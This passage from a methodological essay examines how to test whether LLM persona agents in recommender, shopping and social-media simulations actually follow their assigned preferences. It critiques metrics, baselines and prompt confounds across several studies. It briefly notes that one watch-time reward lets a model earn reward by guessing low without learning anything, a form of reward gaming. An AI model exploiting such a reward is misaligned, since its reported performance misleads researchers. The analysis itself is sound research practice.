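None of these studies asked models how long a persona would watch a video, but a written duration could be useful as a rating. If the cooking agent consistently writes 30 seconds for recipes and 2 seconds for gossip, it has connected the persona to the clips. A duration also gives more detail than a choice between "watch" and "skip". But it is a stated preference, like a score from 0 to 100, because the model gives up nothing by writing a larger number.

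Unlike an ordinary score, a watch time in seconds can also be skewed by the length of the clip. If the prompt includes that length, the model may write larger numbers for longer clips, which would reproduce duration bias without any viewing. A researcher can check for this by listing the same clip as 20 seconds long in one run and 60 seconds long in another. Because the content is the same, a higher figure in the second run reflects the stated length.

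The researcher could make watch time a real choice by revealing each clip gradually. The agent might see the first five seconds of the transcript and frames, then choose between the next five seconds and a new clip, with a limited number of choices for the session. Continuing with gossip would then mean seeing less of everything else. The number of segments still wouldn't be time as a viewer experiences it, but it would record what the agent chose to see.

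### Matching a person's viewing

Some researchers train a model to generate the watch times that a real person would produce. *PersonaAct* describes agents based on two people who let the researchers record their normal use of short-video apps. The data cover 1,719 videos in 27 sessions and include the frames, the speech and each person's actions. The two people liked only 6.5% of the videos, so the researchers used watch time as the main test of whether an agent behaved like the person it was based on.

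To write each persona, an automated interviewer asked the person about their habits, using videos they had watched for a long time, skipped or liked as examples. The finished persona included tastes and personality traits, along with statistics such as typical watch time. The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate the recorded behaviour, then received rewards for accurate predictions. If *d* is the person's watch time and *d̂* is the number the model wrote, the reward for watch time is

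*R* = 1 − min(1, |*d* − *d̂*| / *d*).

An exact match earns 1, and a guess at least twice as long as the real watch time earns nothing. This favours low guesses when a person's viewing is hard to predict. Suppose someone watches half their videos for 2 seconds and half for 20, and the model can't predict which. Guessing 2 seconds every time earns an average of 0.55, while guessing 20 seconds earns 0.50 and guessing the midpoint, 11 seconds, earns 0.275. A model could therefore collect a fair amount of reward without learning anything about the person's interests.

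The researchers tested the agents on later sessions, using two measures of error. One is the average error in seconds. The other, SMAPE, divides each error by the average of the real and predicted times, so it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. SMAPE does not correct for duration bias because its formula doesn't include video length, although *PersonaAct* describes it as adjusting for length.

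| Training | Person A: SMAPE | Person A: error | Person B: SMAPE | Person B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, persona only | 1.161 | 6.69 s | 1.357 | 19.09 s |
| Imitation | 0.683 | 5.61 s | 0.969 | 23.81 s |
| Rewards | 1.305 | 6.26 s | 1.218 | 20.40 s |
| Imitation, then rewards | 0.617 | 5.10 s | 0.860 | 19.08 s |

The full training improved SMAPE for both people, but the agents were still far from accurate. An agent would get a SMAPE of 0.617 by predicting about 9.5 seconds when the person watched for 5. Person A's median watch time was 5 seconds, about the same as the average error. For Person B, training reduced the average error by only a hundredth of a second. Person B occasionally watched for several minutes, and missing a few of those long views could outweigh any improvement on short ones. The published comparison doesn't include a simple baseline, such as predicting the person's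 median time for every video, so it is unclear how much the agents learned from the content.

Even a perfect match between the agent's watch time and a particular person's would show only that the agent can predict that person's behaviour, which is what the researchers trained it to do and what an audit needs. It wouldn't show that the model has any interest in the videos. It also wouldn't show that the agent acts on its persona, because the agent may have learned the person's habits directly from the recordings.

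A further test on Person A suggests that this is largely what happened. Removing the persona from the trained agent raised SMAPE only from 0.617 to 0.633, while keeping the persona but removing the training raised it to 1.161. The written description of the person was almost unnecessary once the model had learned from the person's behaviour. A researcher could also give the trained agent a persona with the opposite tastes. If it still produced the original person's watch times, those times would not be evidence that it was following the new persona.

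Matching a person can also conflict with following that person's stated preferences. If someone dislikes gossip but tends to watch it for 24 seconds, an accurate copy will also write 24 seconds and fail a test of whether it acts on the dislike.

The watch times an agent writes can still affect what a real platform recommends. The researchers used their agents on three Chinese video platforms, Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. On new Bilibili accounts, the variety of recommended content fell by 20% for Person A's agent and 40% for Person B's over 800 interactions. In a separate experiment, the agents browsed as usual for 400 steps, then the software reversed their watch times for another 400, replacing unusually long times with unusually short ones and vice versa.

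The recommendations changed after the reversal. Comedy fell from 17.5% to 6.25% of what Bilibili showed Person A's agent, and several music categories appeared among the ten most common categories. On a scale where 0 means the same mix of categories and 1 means no overlap, the change ranged from 0.11 for Person B on Douyin to 0.34 for Person A on Bilibili. *PersonaAct* reports no comparison with unchanged watch times, so some of the change may have happened without the reversal. The software chose the reversed times by formula, so if a platform adjusts to them as it would to a person's, its estimate of what the agent likes is not independent evidence of a preference.

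### Browsing depth

Browsing depth looks more like a choice, because the agent can stop after every page. But software often gives the agent instructions about when to stop. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested how much those instructions affect the results.

The researchers used two similar simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER, with agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. In both, a persona includes the user's preferences and an activity trait, which is supposed to control how long the agent browses without changing what it likes. They took users with low activity and ran each one twice, once with the original trait and once with high activity. The preferences and the items on each page stayed the same.

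Each agent could browse up to five pages of four items. The researchers controlled the quality of the pages by mixing items that a recommender had ranked near the top for that user with items it had ranked near the bottom, and they put the better items first. With equal numbers of each, the first two pages were all good matches and the last two were all poor ones. With nine poor items for every good one, two of the 20 items were good. The table shows the results for films from the MovieLens dataset, with low activity before each arrow and high activity after it.

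| Simulator | Good to poor items | Pages browsed | Satisfaction | Share of items viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec | 1 to 1 | 1.00 → 3.10 | 3.18 → 7.44 | 0.509 → 0.519 |
| Agent4Rec | 1 to 3 | 1.01 → 4.14 | 3.15 → 6.99 | 0.514 → 0.462 |
| Agent4Rec | 1 to 9 | 1.00 → 3.89 | 3.06 → 6.51 | 0.389 → 0.415 |
| SimUSER | 1 to 1 | 4.44 → 4.97 | 4.85 → 7.12 | 0.409 → 0.513 |
| SimUSER | 1 to 3 | 2.60 → 4.97 | 4.52 → 6.47 | 0.359 → 0.438 |
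| SimUSER | 1 to 9 | 2.02 → 4.99 | 3.89 → 6.03 | 0.310 → 0.393 |

In Agent4Rec, the activity trait had a much larger effect on satisfaction than the films did. High-activity agents with almost nothing suitable to watch gave an average score of 6.51, about twice the 3.18 that low-activity agents gave to the best lists. A developer who tested one recommender on high-activity agents and another on low-activity agents could easily pick the worse one.

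The results for CDs sold on Amazon were similar. Kim and colleagues also varied the personas' other two traits, conformity and diversity. With equal numbers of good and poor items, these traits changed satisfaction by less than one point, while activity changed it by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

The activity trait also affected what the agents chose. High-activity agents picked items whose descriptions were less similar to their personas. Both versions of an agent saw identical pages, so worse recommendations can't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues call this trait interference, meaning that an instruction about how long to browse has weakened the agent's preferences.

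They also compared the categories on each page with those the user had favoured in the past, and found that the match was poorer for high-activity agents. This is weaker evidence that the agents' choices changed, because the measure covers everything on the page, including items the agent ignored. High-activity agents went further down a list that got steadily worse, so their average match would have fallen even if they had chosen perfectly.

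Kim and colleagues used real ratings to test whether active people are less selective too. They measured the correlation between a user's activity and average rating with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposites and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was −0.366 for films and −0.069 for CDs. Ignoring ties, the more active of two film viewers gave the lower average rating about 68% of the time. For CDs this was about 53%, so the relationship was very weak.

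Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents' higher satisfaction is unrealistic because active users have stricter standards. A doubling of satisfaction is hard to defend as normal human behaviour, given the ratings. But people who watch hundreds of films may give lower ratings because they have already seen the ones they were most likely to enjoy. The number of films someone has rated also doesn't measure how many pages they browse in one sitting.

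### Instructions about when to leave

The interference may come from the wording of Agent4Rec's prompts. In the original version that Zhang and colleagues published, a high-activity user is "willing to watch nearly every movie recommended to you" and tolerates unsatisfactory recommendations, while a low-activity user leaves immediately if even slightly dissatisfied. The trait is supposed to concern only how much the user watches, but it also sets how selective and patient the user is. An agent that accepts poor films at high activity may therefore just be following its prompt.

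Kim and colleagues don't print the wording they used, so this can't fully explain their results. But the original wording has spread to other work. *Personas within Parameters* (2025), which trains small models to imitate users, includes a prompt describing an occasional viewer who is curious only about films that strictly match their taste. A researcher who adds this description to the cooking persona also tells the agent to be strict about cooking.

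Agent4Rec's prompts also describe viewing more than two pages as a little tiring, more than three as tiring and more than four as very tiring. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that agents left after about three pages whichever recommender they used. People tire gradually, and interesting material can delay it, but these agents' tiredness is written into the prompt, so the page on which they leave may mostly reflect how the researchers worded it.

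Kim and colleagues' remedy, which they call PQA, gives the agent a standard for judging each page. The software finds the user's five favourite categories and counts how many of them each item in an earlier session belonged to. The average for session *i* is *oᵢ*. The user's standard, *μ*, is a weighted average over all sessions that gives more weight to recent ones:

*μ* = Σ *wᵢoᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 0.9ⁱ / Σ 0.9ʲ and *i* = 0 is the latest session.

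The software makes the same calculation for the current page and divides the result by *μ*. Suppose a user's past clips matched an average of 0.8 favourite categories each, and a new page has two cooking clips that match one category each and two gossip clips that match none. The page averages 0.5, so its ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. Under the thresholds for films, this page is poor because its ratio is below 0.7. A good page needs a ratio of about 1.

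The agent sees this label, and its prompt includes rules for using it. The agent must view at least one more page after a good one and must leave after two poor pages in a row, whatever its activity level. It also must not let its activity level change how it assesses the page. With PQA, low-activity agents in Agent4Rec no longer left while good items remained, and high-activity agents in both simulators browsed fewer poor pages. Satisfaction also depended less on activity level.

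Kim and colleagues then used the agents' choices as extra training data for a recommender and tested it on real users' choices. The score measured how high the recommender placed the right item among its top five suggestions. For films, data from low-activity agents in Agent4Rec gave a score of 0.282 without PQA and 0.305 with it. With data from high-activity agents, the score hardly changed, from 0.2945 to 0.2950. GPT-4o also rated the behaviour of Agent4Rec's agents as more human with PQA, raising their average for films from 3.57 to 4.15 out of 5. SimUSER's rating rose much less, from 4.26 to 4.35. No people took part in this evaluation, so it shows only that one language model rated another's behaviour as more believable.

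The remedy also rates pages entirely by category, so a page of dull cooking clips would pass, and an excellent clip from an unfamiliar category would count against its page. An invented persona has no viewing history for calculating *μ*, so the researcher would have to make up a standard for the cooking agent. More importantly, the rules make much of the decision that an agent test is meant to observe. If the cooking agent leaves after two pages of gossip because the software labelled them poor and instructed it to leave, its departure is evidence that the software works, not that the agent acts on its stated preferences.

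How far an agent browses can depend on the content if the prompt doesn't already determine it. SimUSER's low-activity agents browsed 4.44 pages of films when half the items were good, 2.60 when a quarter were and 2.02 when a tenth were. This pattern wasn't visible among its high-activity agents, which went through nearly all five pages every time, or among Agent4Rec's low-activity agents, which almost always left after the first page. An agent test would therefore need a high page limit and a prompt that doesn't mention activity or tiredness. The researcher could give the cooking agent one feed with only cooking clips and another with only gossip, then repeat both with a persona that has the opposite tastes. If each persona browsed further in the feed it was supposed to like, that would be evidence that the agent had acted on its assigned preferences.

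## Likes, selections and refusals as evidence of preference

Likes are better evidence of an agent's preferences than watch time, because a like has no duration that a long clip or a slow computer could inflate, and because the model picks it from a list of actions that usually includes doing nothing. Similarly, in the experiments with people on a copied social media site, participants' politics predicted what they liked far better than what they opened.

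An agent gives up nothing by liking a clip, and if it likes every clip in the feed, its likes don't show a preference. Its likes for cooking clips are evidence of a preference only if it withholds likes from other clips, so researchers have to count refusals as well as likes.

### Two acceptance rates

Suppose a like counts as accepting a clip and any other response counts as refusing it. The cooking agent's acceptance rate for matching items is the share of the cooking clips it saw that it liked, and its rate for mismatching items is the share of the gossip clips it saw that it liked. The table compares two invented agents that each saw 100 clips on each topic.

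| Agent | Cooking clips accepted | Gossip clips accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 55 points |

Counting only accepted cooking clips would rate the lenient agent above the strict one, 95 to 60, and an agent that accepted everything would score 100. Counting only refused gossip would give a perfect score to an agent that never does anything. The difference between the acceptance rates for cooking and gossip is zero for both the agent that accepts everything and the one that does nothing, and it is more than twice as large for the strict agent as for the lenient one. With 100 clips on each topic, chance could easily move either difference by about ten points, which is too little to put the lenient agent ahead.

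The difference can still mislead on its own. An agent that accepts all cooking clips and 45% of gossip has the same 55-point difference as the strict agent, but someone who hates gossip would much rather have the strict one choose for them. The difference is also small for any agent that rarely acts. An agent that liked 6% of cooking clips and 0.5% of gossip would have a difference of 5.5 points, although it would be 12 times as likely to like a cooking clip as a gossip clip, the same ratio as for the strict agent. It is therefore best to report both rates.

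The researcher also has to decide before the run what counts as acceptance. If reading replies counts, an agent that reads the replies to gossip posts because it disapproves of gossip will look tolerant of it.

### Shoppers that overlook their requirements

There is some evidence that language models playing a user accept too much. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as simulated shoppers. Each of its 360 personas had preferences, which a product would ideally meet, and "dealbreakers", which it had to meet. The shopper chatted with a sales agent that could search a catalogue of 468 products, including clothing, laptops, smartwatches and games. The shopper ended the conversation by adding a product to its cart or leaving without one. GPT-5.2 played the sales agent throughout.

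Each persona came with a list of acceptable products, so the researchers could score the decision without using another model as a judge. A conversation scored 1 if the shopper bought an acceptable product that the sales agent had recommended, or if it left and none of the recommended products was acceptable. Everything else scored 0. GPT-5.6 had the highest average, 0.731, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.723. The open models scored between 0.417 and 0.517 before additional training.

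Pruksachatkun and colleagues describe the shoppers as overly lenient and publish conversations in which shoppers bought products that violated their dealbreakers. In one, GPT-5.6 played a shopper who needed sweatpants in a breathable, moisture-wicking fabric. The sales agent warned that no pair in the selection was labeled moisture-wicking, but the shopper bought a pair anyway. The purchase may not have violated the dealbreaker, because the pair contained nylon and the shopper's prompt included a note that nylon is often associated with moisture-wicking. The sales agent's tone also led some shoppers to buy unsuitable products and others to turn down suitable ones.

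The score can't show how much of the problem is leniency, because it combines wrong purchases with wrong refusals. Suppose the sales agent offers something acceptable in half of all conversations. A shopper that always buys when it should, but also buys in 54% of the conversations where it should leave, scores 0.73. A shopper that never buys anything unsuitable, but buys in only 46% of the conversations where it should, gets the same score. Researchers could distinguish the two by using the same conversations to calculate separate acceptance rates for those with an acceptable offer and those without one.

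The formula also counts a refusal as correct if the shopper leaves before the sales agent has recommended anything, because no recommended product was acceptable. As written, it would give a perfect score to a shopper that always left at once. The open model Qwen3 left in its first turn in about 27% of conversations. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report such exits separately, and suspect that the model had trouble with the format for actions. Before seeing any laptops, another open model, GLM-4.6V, tried to buy a "Basic Laptop for Freelance Writing", a product it had made up. Researchers shouldn't count actions like these as choices.

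An instruction about style can also change decisions. When the researchers prompted shoppers to write more like real people, the score of the open model Gemma 3 fell from 0.417 to 0.249 and GLM's from 0.517 to 0.388, while Qwen3's hardly changed. Adding a request for casual, human-sounding comments to a cooking persona might therefore reduce adherence, even if the request doesn't mention cooking or gossip.

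Training helped more than prompting did. The researchers trained Gemma 3 on conversations about women's clothing and rewarded it partly for correct decisions. Its average score on the other four product categories, which it had not trained on, rose from 0.34 to 0.65. This suggests that the model learned something general about applying requirements.

### Customers who stay interested

CustomerSim compares models with rules its designers wrote, while *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares them with people spending their own money. Its data come from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Payment records show that 793 of these customers bought the service.

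At three points in each sampled conversation, Chen gave a model the customer's profile and the real conversation so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. In a separate request, Chen had a model classify both the real and simulated messages by how close the customer was to buying, on a scale of 0 (resisting), 1 (exploring), 2 (engaging), 3 (considering) and 4 (deciding). Because both messages followed the same conversation, any difference in their scores came from the writer or the classification.

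The main test covered 374 conversations. Simulated messages were 0.09 steps closer to buying than real ones for customers who eventually bought, and 0.40 steps closer for those who never did. The table shows what changed among the non-buyers.

| Stage of non-buyers' messages | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |

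Where one real parent wrote "Busy", for example, the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The simulated customers showed more interest than real ones but were no more likely to be about to buy. This is weaker than evidence that they accepted too readily. The equivalent in a feed might be an agent that opens gossip clips and asks questions in the comments but never presses "like".

Part of the contrast between buyers and non-buyers would appear even with an unbiased simulator. The real customers knew how interested they were, while the model had to infer it from the profile and conversation. If it assigned everyone average interest, it would overstate the interest of non-buyers and understate that of buyers. It overstated the interest of non-buyers but didn't understate that of buyers, which suggests a general bias towards interest.

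Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested, perfunctory or impatient. In a test on 200 conversations, this almost eliminated the average error, but it left non-buyers 0.10 steps too close to buying and put buyers 0.19 steps too far away. Chen concludes that prompting can't fix the problem, because the model learned to disengage but not which people should. Unbiased guesses based on too little information would produce the same pattern. That explanation doesn't apply to the cooking agent, since its persona states what it dislikes.

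The result still illustrates how an instruction about how readily to act can shift both acceptance rates by similar amounts, whereas acting on a preference widens the gap between them. Permission to be uninterested made simulated buyers and simulated non-buyers less keen by almost the same amount. If a similar instruction took the lenient agent from 95% and 70% to 75% and 50%, the agent would like much less gossip, but the difference would still be 25 points.

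Persuasive messages increased the excess interest. After a sales pitch, 75.2% of simulated messages were in the "considering" stage, compared with 45.3% of real ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. Many gossip titles are short sales pitches. If the gossip clips in a test have titles like "You won't believe what he said to her" and the cooking clips have titles like "Leek soup", the agent's gossip rate may partly measure its response to the sales pitch. The researcher can give clips on both topics a mix of plain and teasing titles.

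### Instructions to engage

Some prompts ask for activity directly. The prompt in the X audit, for example, nudged the agent to act on at least one post in every five. Each request to the model covered a single post and, as Morosini and colleagues describe it, left out the earlier posts and what the agent had done with them. An agent in this position cannot tell whether it has just ignored four posts in a row.

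An agent told to respond to one in five posts could disregard the instruction, or it could lower its standards for every post because any of them might count toward the quota. Lower standards would raise its acceptance rates both for posts that match its stated preferences and for posts that don't. A researcher could search the agent's logged reasons for signs that it acted to meet the quota, but those reasons don't always include what influenced its choices.

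The effect is easier to calculate if the agent can remember its earlier actions. If the feed showed only gossip, the agent would have to act on at least 20% of the clips to obey the instruction, however much its persona disliked them, so the strict agent's gossip rate would rise from 5% to 20%. If one-tenth of the feed were cooking, the strict agent would act on six of the ten cooking clips in every 100 and would need to act on 14 of the 90 gossip clips, a gossip rate of about 16%. The agent would look less faithful to its persona because the researcher had given it conflicting instructions.

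The quota did little harm in the audit, because every account with the same persona had it. In an agent test, it is safer to leave it out and show more clips if likes are rare. If the agent likes nothing on a feed full of gossip, that is a valid result.

### Norms, page size and popularity

A prompt without a quota can still change how often agents engage with posts. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network similar to the Chinese platform Weibo. Its 558 agents all ran on a small Qwen model and had profiles based on real users. The simulation began with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek. Agents could like a post, repost it, quote it with a comment, or read it without reacting.

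The researchers varied what the prompt said about other users' habits. One version gave no such information. Another described liking as the usual reaction, with about 80% likes, 15% reposts and 5% quotes. A third described reposting as usual, with about 90% reposts and 10% quotes. These figures covered only the mix of reactions, not how often to react instead of just reading.

When the prompt gave no information about habits, likes made up between 4.1% and 9.5% of actions, depending on how many posts the agent saw at once. When the prompt described liking as usual, they made up between 14.5% and 24.8%. When it described reposting as usual, likes fell to between 0.1% and 2.9%, and reposts rose from below 0.2% to between 1.6% and 5.5%. These changes came from the prompt, not from a new interest in DeepSeek. Similarly, the cooking agent may like more posts if its prompt mentions that people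 on the platform mostly "like" things, even if its interest in cooking is the same.

Page size also affected engagement. The researchers gave agents about 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts at a time. With no information about habits, agents had 73% lower odds of engaging with a post that had little previous engagement on the largest pages than on the smallest. A researcher who shows cooking clips in small batches and gossip in large ones could therefore create a difference in their acceptance rates. Comparing two agents is also unfair if one sees longer pages.

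Each post displayed its running totals of likes and shares, and agents were much more likely to engage with popular posts. This result is only an association, because Peng and colleagues didn't set the totals. The agents may have been following the crowd, but they all used the same model, so a post that appealed to one probably appealed to many and would have become popular even if none of them had looked at the totals. The experiments provide good evidence about norms and page size, which the researchers did control.

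A test can show whether popularity influences an agent's choices by assigning like totals at random. One copy of the agent sees a gossip clip with 12 likes and another sees the same clip with 40,000. If, across many clips, the agent accepts more often when the total is high, it is responding to popularity. The simplest way to prevent this is to hide the totals, though doing so makes the feed less realistic.

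### What models pick without a persona

Models also have habits of their own when they aren't given a user to imitate. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model received the text of 100 randomly sampled posts and returned its top ten. The researchers used six prompts and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, platform and prompt. The models picked 54,000 of the 540,000 posts they were shown, though the researchers describe all 540,000 as selections.

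The prompts differed only in their opening line. The neutral version was "Rank these posts", while others asked for posts that would be most interesting, popular, engaging, informative or likely to start a debate. The models saw no author names, like counts or personas.

All three models favoured polarising posts under nearly every prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the posts they picked under the neutral prompt scored on average 0.21 higher for polarisation than the available posts. Only the prompt about debate produced a larger gap, at 0.23. The models also favoured posts about news and social concerns over posts about daily life, especially under these two prompts. On X, they over-represented left-leaning authors by about nine percentage points, although the pool contained more right-leaning authors and the models saw only the text of the posts. That figure is less certain, because other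 language models had inferred the authors' politics and left more than a third of them unclassified.

Other apparent tastes depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked for engaging posts, Claude's picks were more toxic than the pool by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini's by 0.12. When it asked for informative posts, both models' picks were less toxic than the pool by 0.10. GPT-4o Mini's picks changed in the same direction, but less. Claude has probably learned that toxic posts attract reactions, and so picks them when asked for engaging posts. An observer who saw only one of these logs might conclude instead that Claude enjoys toxic posts or that it avoids them.

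The models ranked posts and had to return ten even if they would have refused all 100, so the study can't show whether models accept too much. It does show that a model without a persona is far from indifferent. Pagan and colleagues did not report results for cooking or gossip, but a preference for heated posts over posts about daily life could easily make gossip more attractive to a model than a soup recipe. A word like "engaging" in the prompt might strengthen this effect.

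### Running the agent without a persona and with the tastes reversed

The cooking agent's two acceptance rates could reflect its persona, the model's habits or something else in the prompt. The researcher can separate these causes by repeating the run without a persona, and again with the liked and disliked topics swapped, keeping everything else the same.

The table gives invented results for five agents. Each pair of numbers is the percentage of cooking clips the agent accepted, followed by the percentage of gossip clips.

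| Original persona | No persona | Swapped persona | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 5 | 30 / 30 | 5 / 60 | The agent follows the persona |
| 60 / 5 | 60 / 5 | 60 / 5 | The model favours cooking anyway, and the persona has no effect |
| 60 / 5 | 45 / 15 | 30 / 40 | The persona and the model's habits both contribute |
| 95 / 70 | 70 / 70 | 70 / 95 | The agent acts on the liking but ignores the dislike |
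| 95 / 70 | 95 / 95 | 70 / 95 | The model accepts nearly everything, and only the dislike has an effect |

The first three rows all show the strict agent's rates of 60% and 5%, but each row has a different explanation. A test of only the original persona would have given all three agents the same score.

The swap also makes it possible to estimate how much the persona contributes. Let *g* be the cooking rate minus the gossip rate under the original persona, and let *s* be the same difference under the swapped persona. Then

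effect of the persona = (*g* − *s*) / 2,

lean towards cooking whatever the persona = (*g* + *s*) / 2.

In the first row, *g* is 55 and *s* is −55, so the persona accounts for all 55 points and there is no lean. In the second row, both are 55, so the lean accounts for all 55 points. In the third, *g* is 55 and *s* is −10, which gives 32.5 points for the persona and 22.5 for the lean. Anything that makes cooking clips more attractive by the same amount in both runs, such as better titles or higher like counts, is counted in the lean and doesn't inflate the persona's effect.

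The swap can't distinguish the last two agents, because they behave identically under both personas. Only the run without a persona shows that one ignores its dislikes while the other likes almost everything by default. The first needs a better way of applying its dislikes, whereas the second might improve if the prompt told it to be more selective.

A run without a persona isn't a neutral baseline, though. Peng and colleagues found that agents strongly favoured liking over reposting even when the prompt gave no information about habits, and they caution against treating a default prompt as neutral. Removing the persona may also change the task. Without a user to play, a model might judge which clips are suitable for the general public, or like nothing. This is one reason the 30-point no-persona difference in the third row needn't equal the 22.5-point difference from the swap. The researcher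 can add a run with a persona of similar length whose tastes are irrelevant to the feed, such as one that likes gardening and dislikes football. If its results resemble those of the no-persona run, having a persona probably doesn't change much by itself.

Swapping the persona's likes and dislikes can also distort the results. "Likes cooking clips and dislikes celebrity gossip" puts cooking first, and a straightforward swap puts gossip first, so an agent that pays more attention to whichever topic comes first could appear to follow both personas. Running each persona with its two halves in both orders would reveal this. A model might also tend to avoid playing someone who enjoys gossip about a real person's divorce. It would then follow the original persona well and the swapped one badly, and the formula would count the avoidance as a lean towards cooking. Repeating the swap with two harmless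 topics, such as cooking and gardening, would help to show whether the agent has trouble with assigned preferences in general or only with gossip.

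## How the mix of content shown changes the score

An agent's score can change because the mix of clips in its feed has changed, even if the agent treats every clip the same way as before. This can happen even when the recommender doesn't learn from the agent during the test, and such learning adds further problems.

### One agent, two feeds

Suppose the cooking agent always watches 80% of the cooking clips it sees and 20% of the gossip clips, and the researcher scores it by the share of its watched clips that are about cooking. In a feed of 80 cooking clips and 20 gossip clips, it watches 64 cooking clips and 4 gossip clips, so it scores 94%. In a feed of 20 cooking clips and 80 gossip clips, it watches 16 of each and scores 50%.

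The table compares it with a random agent, which ignores the topic and watches half of everything.

| | Cooking-heavy feed (80 cooking, 20 gossip) | Gossip-heavy feed (20 cooking, 80 gossip) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking agent | 64 of 68 watched clips are cooking (94%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Random agent | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

On either feed, the cooking agent scores much higher than the random agent. But if the researcher tested the random agent on the cooking-heavy feed and the cooking agent on the gossip-heavy one, the random agent would score higher, 80% to 50%.

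The score mixes up two ratios:

cooking-to-gossip ratio among watched clips = cooking-to-gossip ratio in the feed × (cooking rate / gossip rate).

The agent determines only the last part, which is 80 / 20 = 4 for the cooking agent. The cooking-heavy feed multiplies this by 4, giving 16 cooking clips for every gossip clip. The gossip-heavy feed multiplies it by a quarter, giving one cooking clip for every gossip clip. For the random agent the last part is 1, so its score equals the ratio of cooking to gossip clips in the feed.

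The mix also affects how active an agent looks. The cooking agent watches 68 clips in one feed and 32 in the other. Similarly, agents in Agent4Rec, the film simulator, watched 31% of the films that a random recommender showed them and 50% of those from the best recommender. That difference is useful to a developer comparing recommenders, but it doesn't mean the agents had become more interested in films.

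The score still depends on the mix of clips if it counts correct actions, so that skipping gossip earns as much credit as watching cooking. The cooking agent scores 80% in both feeds on this measure only because it is equally accurate on both topics. An agent that watches 60% of cooking clips and 5% of gossip clips would score 67% in the cooking-heavy feed and 88% in the gossip-heavy one. An agent that skips everything would score 20% and 80%.

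### The same effect with films

In the Agent4Rec experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave agents lists of 20 films and asked them to pick out the ones their human counterparts had watched. 69% of the picks were correct when the person had watched half the list, but only 21% were correct when the person had watched a tenth of it. They attribute the drop to hallucination, suggesting that the model tends to pick a fixed number of films whatever the list contains.

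The published figures suggest a simpler explanation. The agents found 75% of the watched films in lists split evenly between watched and unwatched films, and 78% in lists with nine unwatched films for every watched one. The published accuracy implies that they also wrongly picked about 36% of the unwatched films in the even lists and 40% in the others. The agents' behaviour therefore barely changed, but the uneven lists contained a larger share of unwatched films for them to pick wrongly.

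The number of picks also supports this explanation. At these rates, agents averaged about 11 picks each from the even lists and just under nine from the others. If they had been picking a set number, they would have made about 11 picks from both kinds of list. If they had kept exactly the same rates as in the even lists, they would have made about eight picks each from the others, with about 19% of them correct, which is close to what happened.

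Guessing would have been right 50% of the time in the even lists and 10% in the others. The agents were right 1.4 times as often as guessing in the lists where they seemed to do well, and 2.1 times as often in the lists where they seemed to fail. They still picked a lot of films that the person hadn't watched, though the person might have liked some of them.

### Rates and random agents

The simplest fix is to divide the number of clips accepted by the number shown, separately for each topic, which gives the acceptance rates described in the previous section. In both feeds, the cooking agent accepts 80% of cooking clips and 20% of gossip clips, and the random agent accepts 50% of each. The mix then affects only how precise the rates are. With 20 gossip clips, chance could easily move the gossip rate up or down by 18 percentage points, compared with about nine points for 80 clips.

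Some scores can't be split by topic, such as a judge's overall rating of how well the agent stayed in character. A random agent can show how much of such a score is possible without following any preference. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) included a random agent when they measured the share of simulated online shoppers' actions that fitted their persona's stated shopping style and preferences. The random agent scored 36.1%, an agent built like those in Agent4Rec scored 52.4%, and AlignUSER, which they had trained on real people's shopping sessions, scored 82.4%.

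The Agent4Rec shopper's score of 52.4% is only about a quarter of the way from the score for random behaviour to a perfect score, while AlignUSER's is almost three quarters of the way. Without the random baseline, 52.4% might suggest that the Agent4Rec shopper acted on its persona about half the time.

This rescaling helps compare agents shown the same items, but it doesn't make scores from different feeds comparable. Measured by the share of watched clips that are about cooking, the cooking agent gets 71% of the way from random to perfect in the cooking-heavy feed but only 38% in the gossip-heavy one.

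The random agent also has to see the same items as the agent under test. In the shopping experiment, the random agent visited an average of 2.4 pages per session, compared with 5.3 for real people and 5.1 for AlignUSER. Giving both agents the same fixed list of clips prevents this difference. The random agent should also be about as active as the agent under test, because an agent that rarely watches anything scores well for skipping gossip.

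A researcher can get a matched baseline from the log by keeping the number of watched clips the same and picking at random which clips count as watched. The cooking agent watched 68 clips in the cooking-heavy feed, and a random selection of 68 would include 54.4 cooking clips on average. It watched 32 in the gossip-heavy feed, where a random selection would include 6.4 on average. The agent actually watched 64 and 16 cooking clips, 9.6 more than the average in each feed, while a random selection typically differs from the average by only about two clips. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation in either feed, even though the score was 94% in the cooking-heavy feed and 50% in the gossip-heavy one.

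The excess of 9.6 depends on the mix of topics in the feed, and would be 15 if the feed were split evenly between them. Only a run without the persona can test whether the persona had any effect, so beating a random agent isn't enough to show it.

Bougie and colleagues swap the headings for precision (the share of picks that were correct) and recall (the share of watched films that the agents found) when they reprint the Agent4Rec film results. As a result, their table seems to show that agents found only 21% of the watched films in the hardest lists. The accuracy figures in the same table fit only the original headings.

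### Randomly chosen clips

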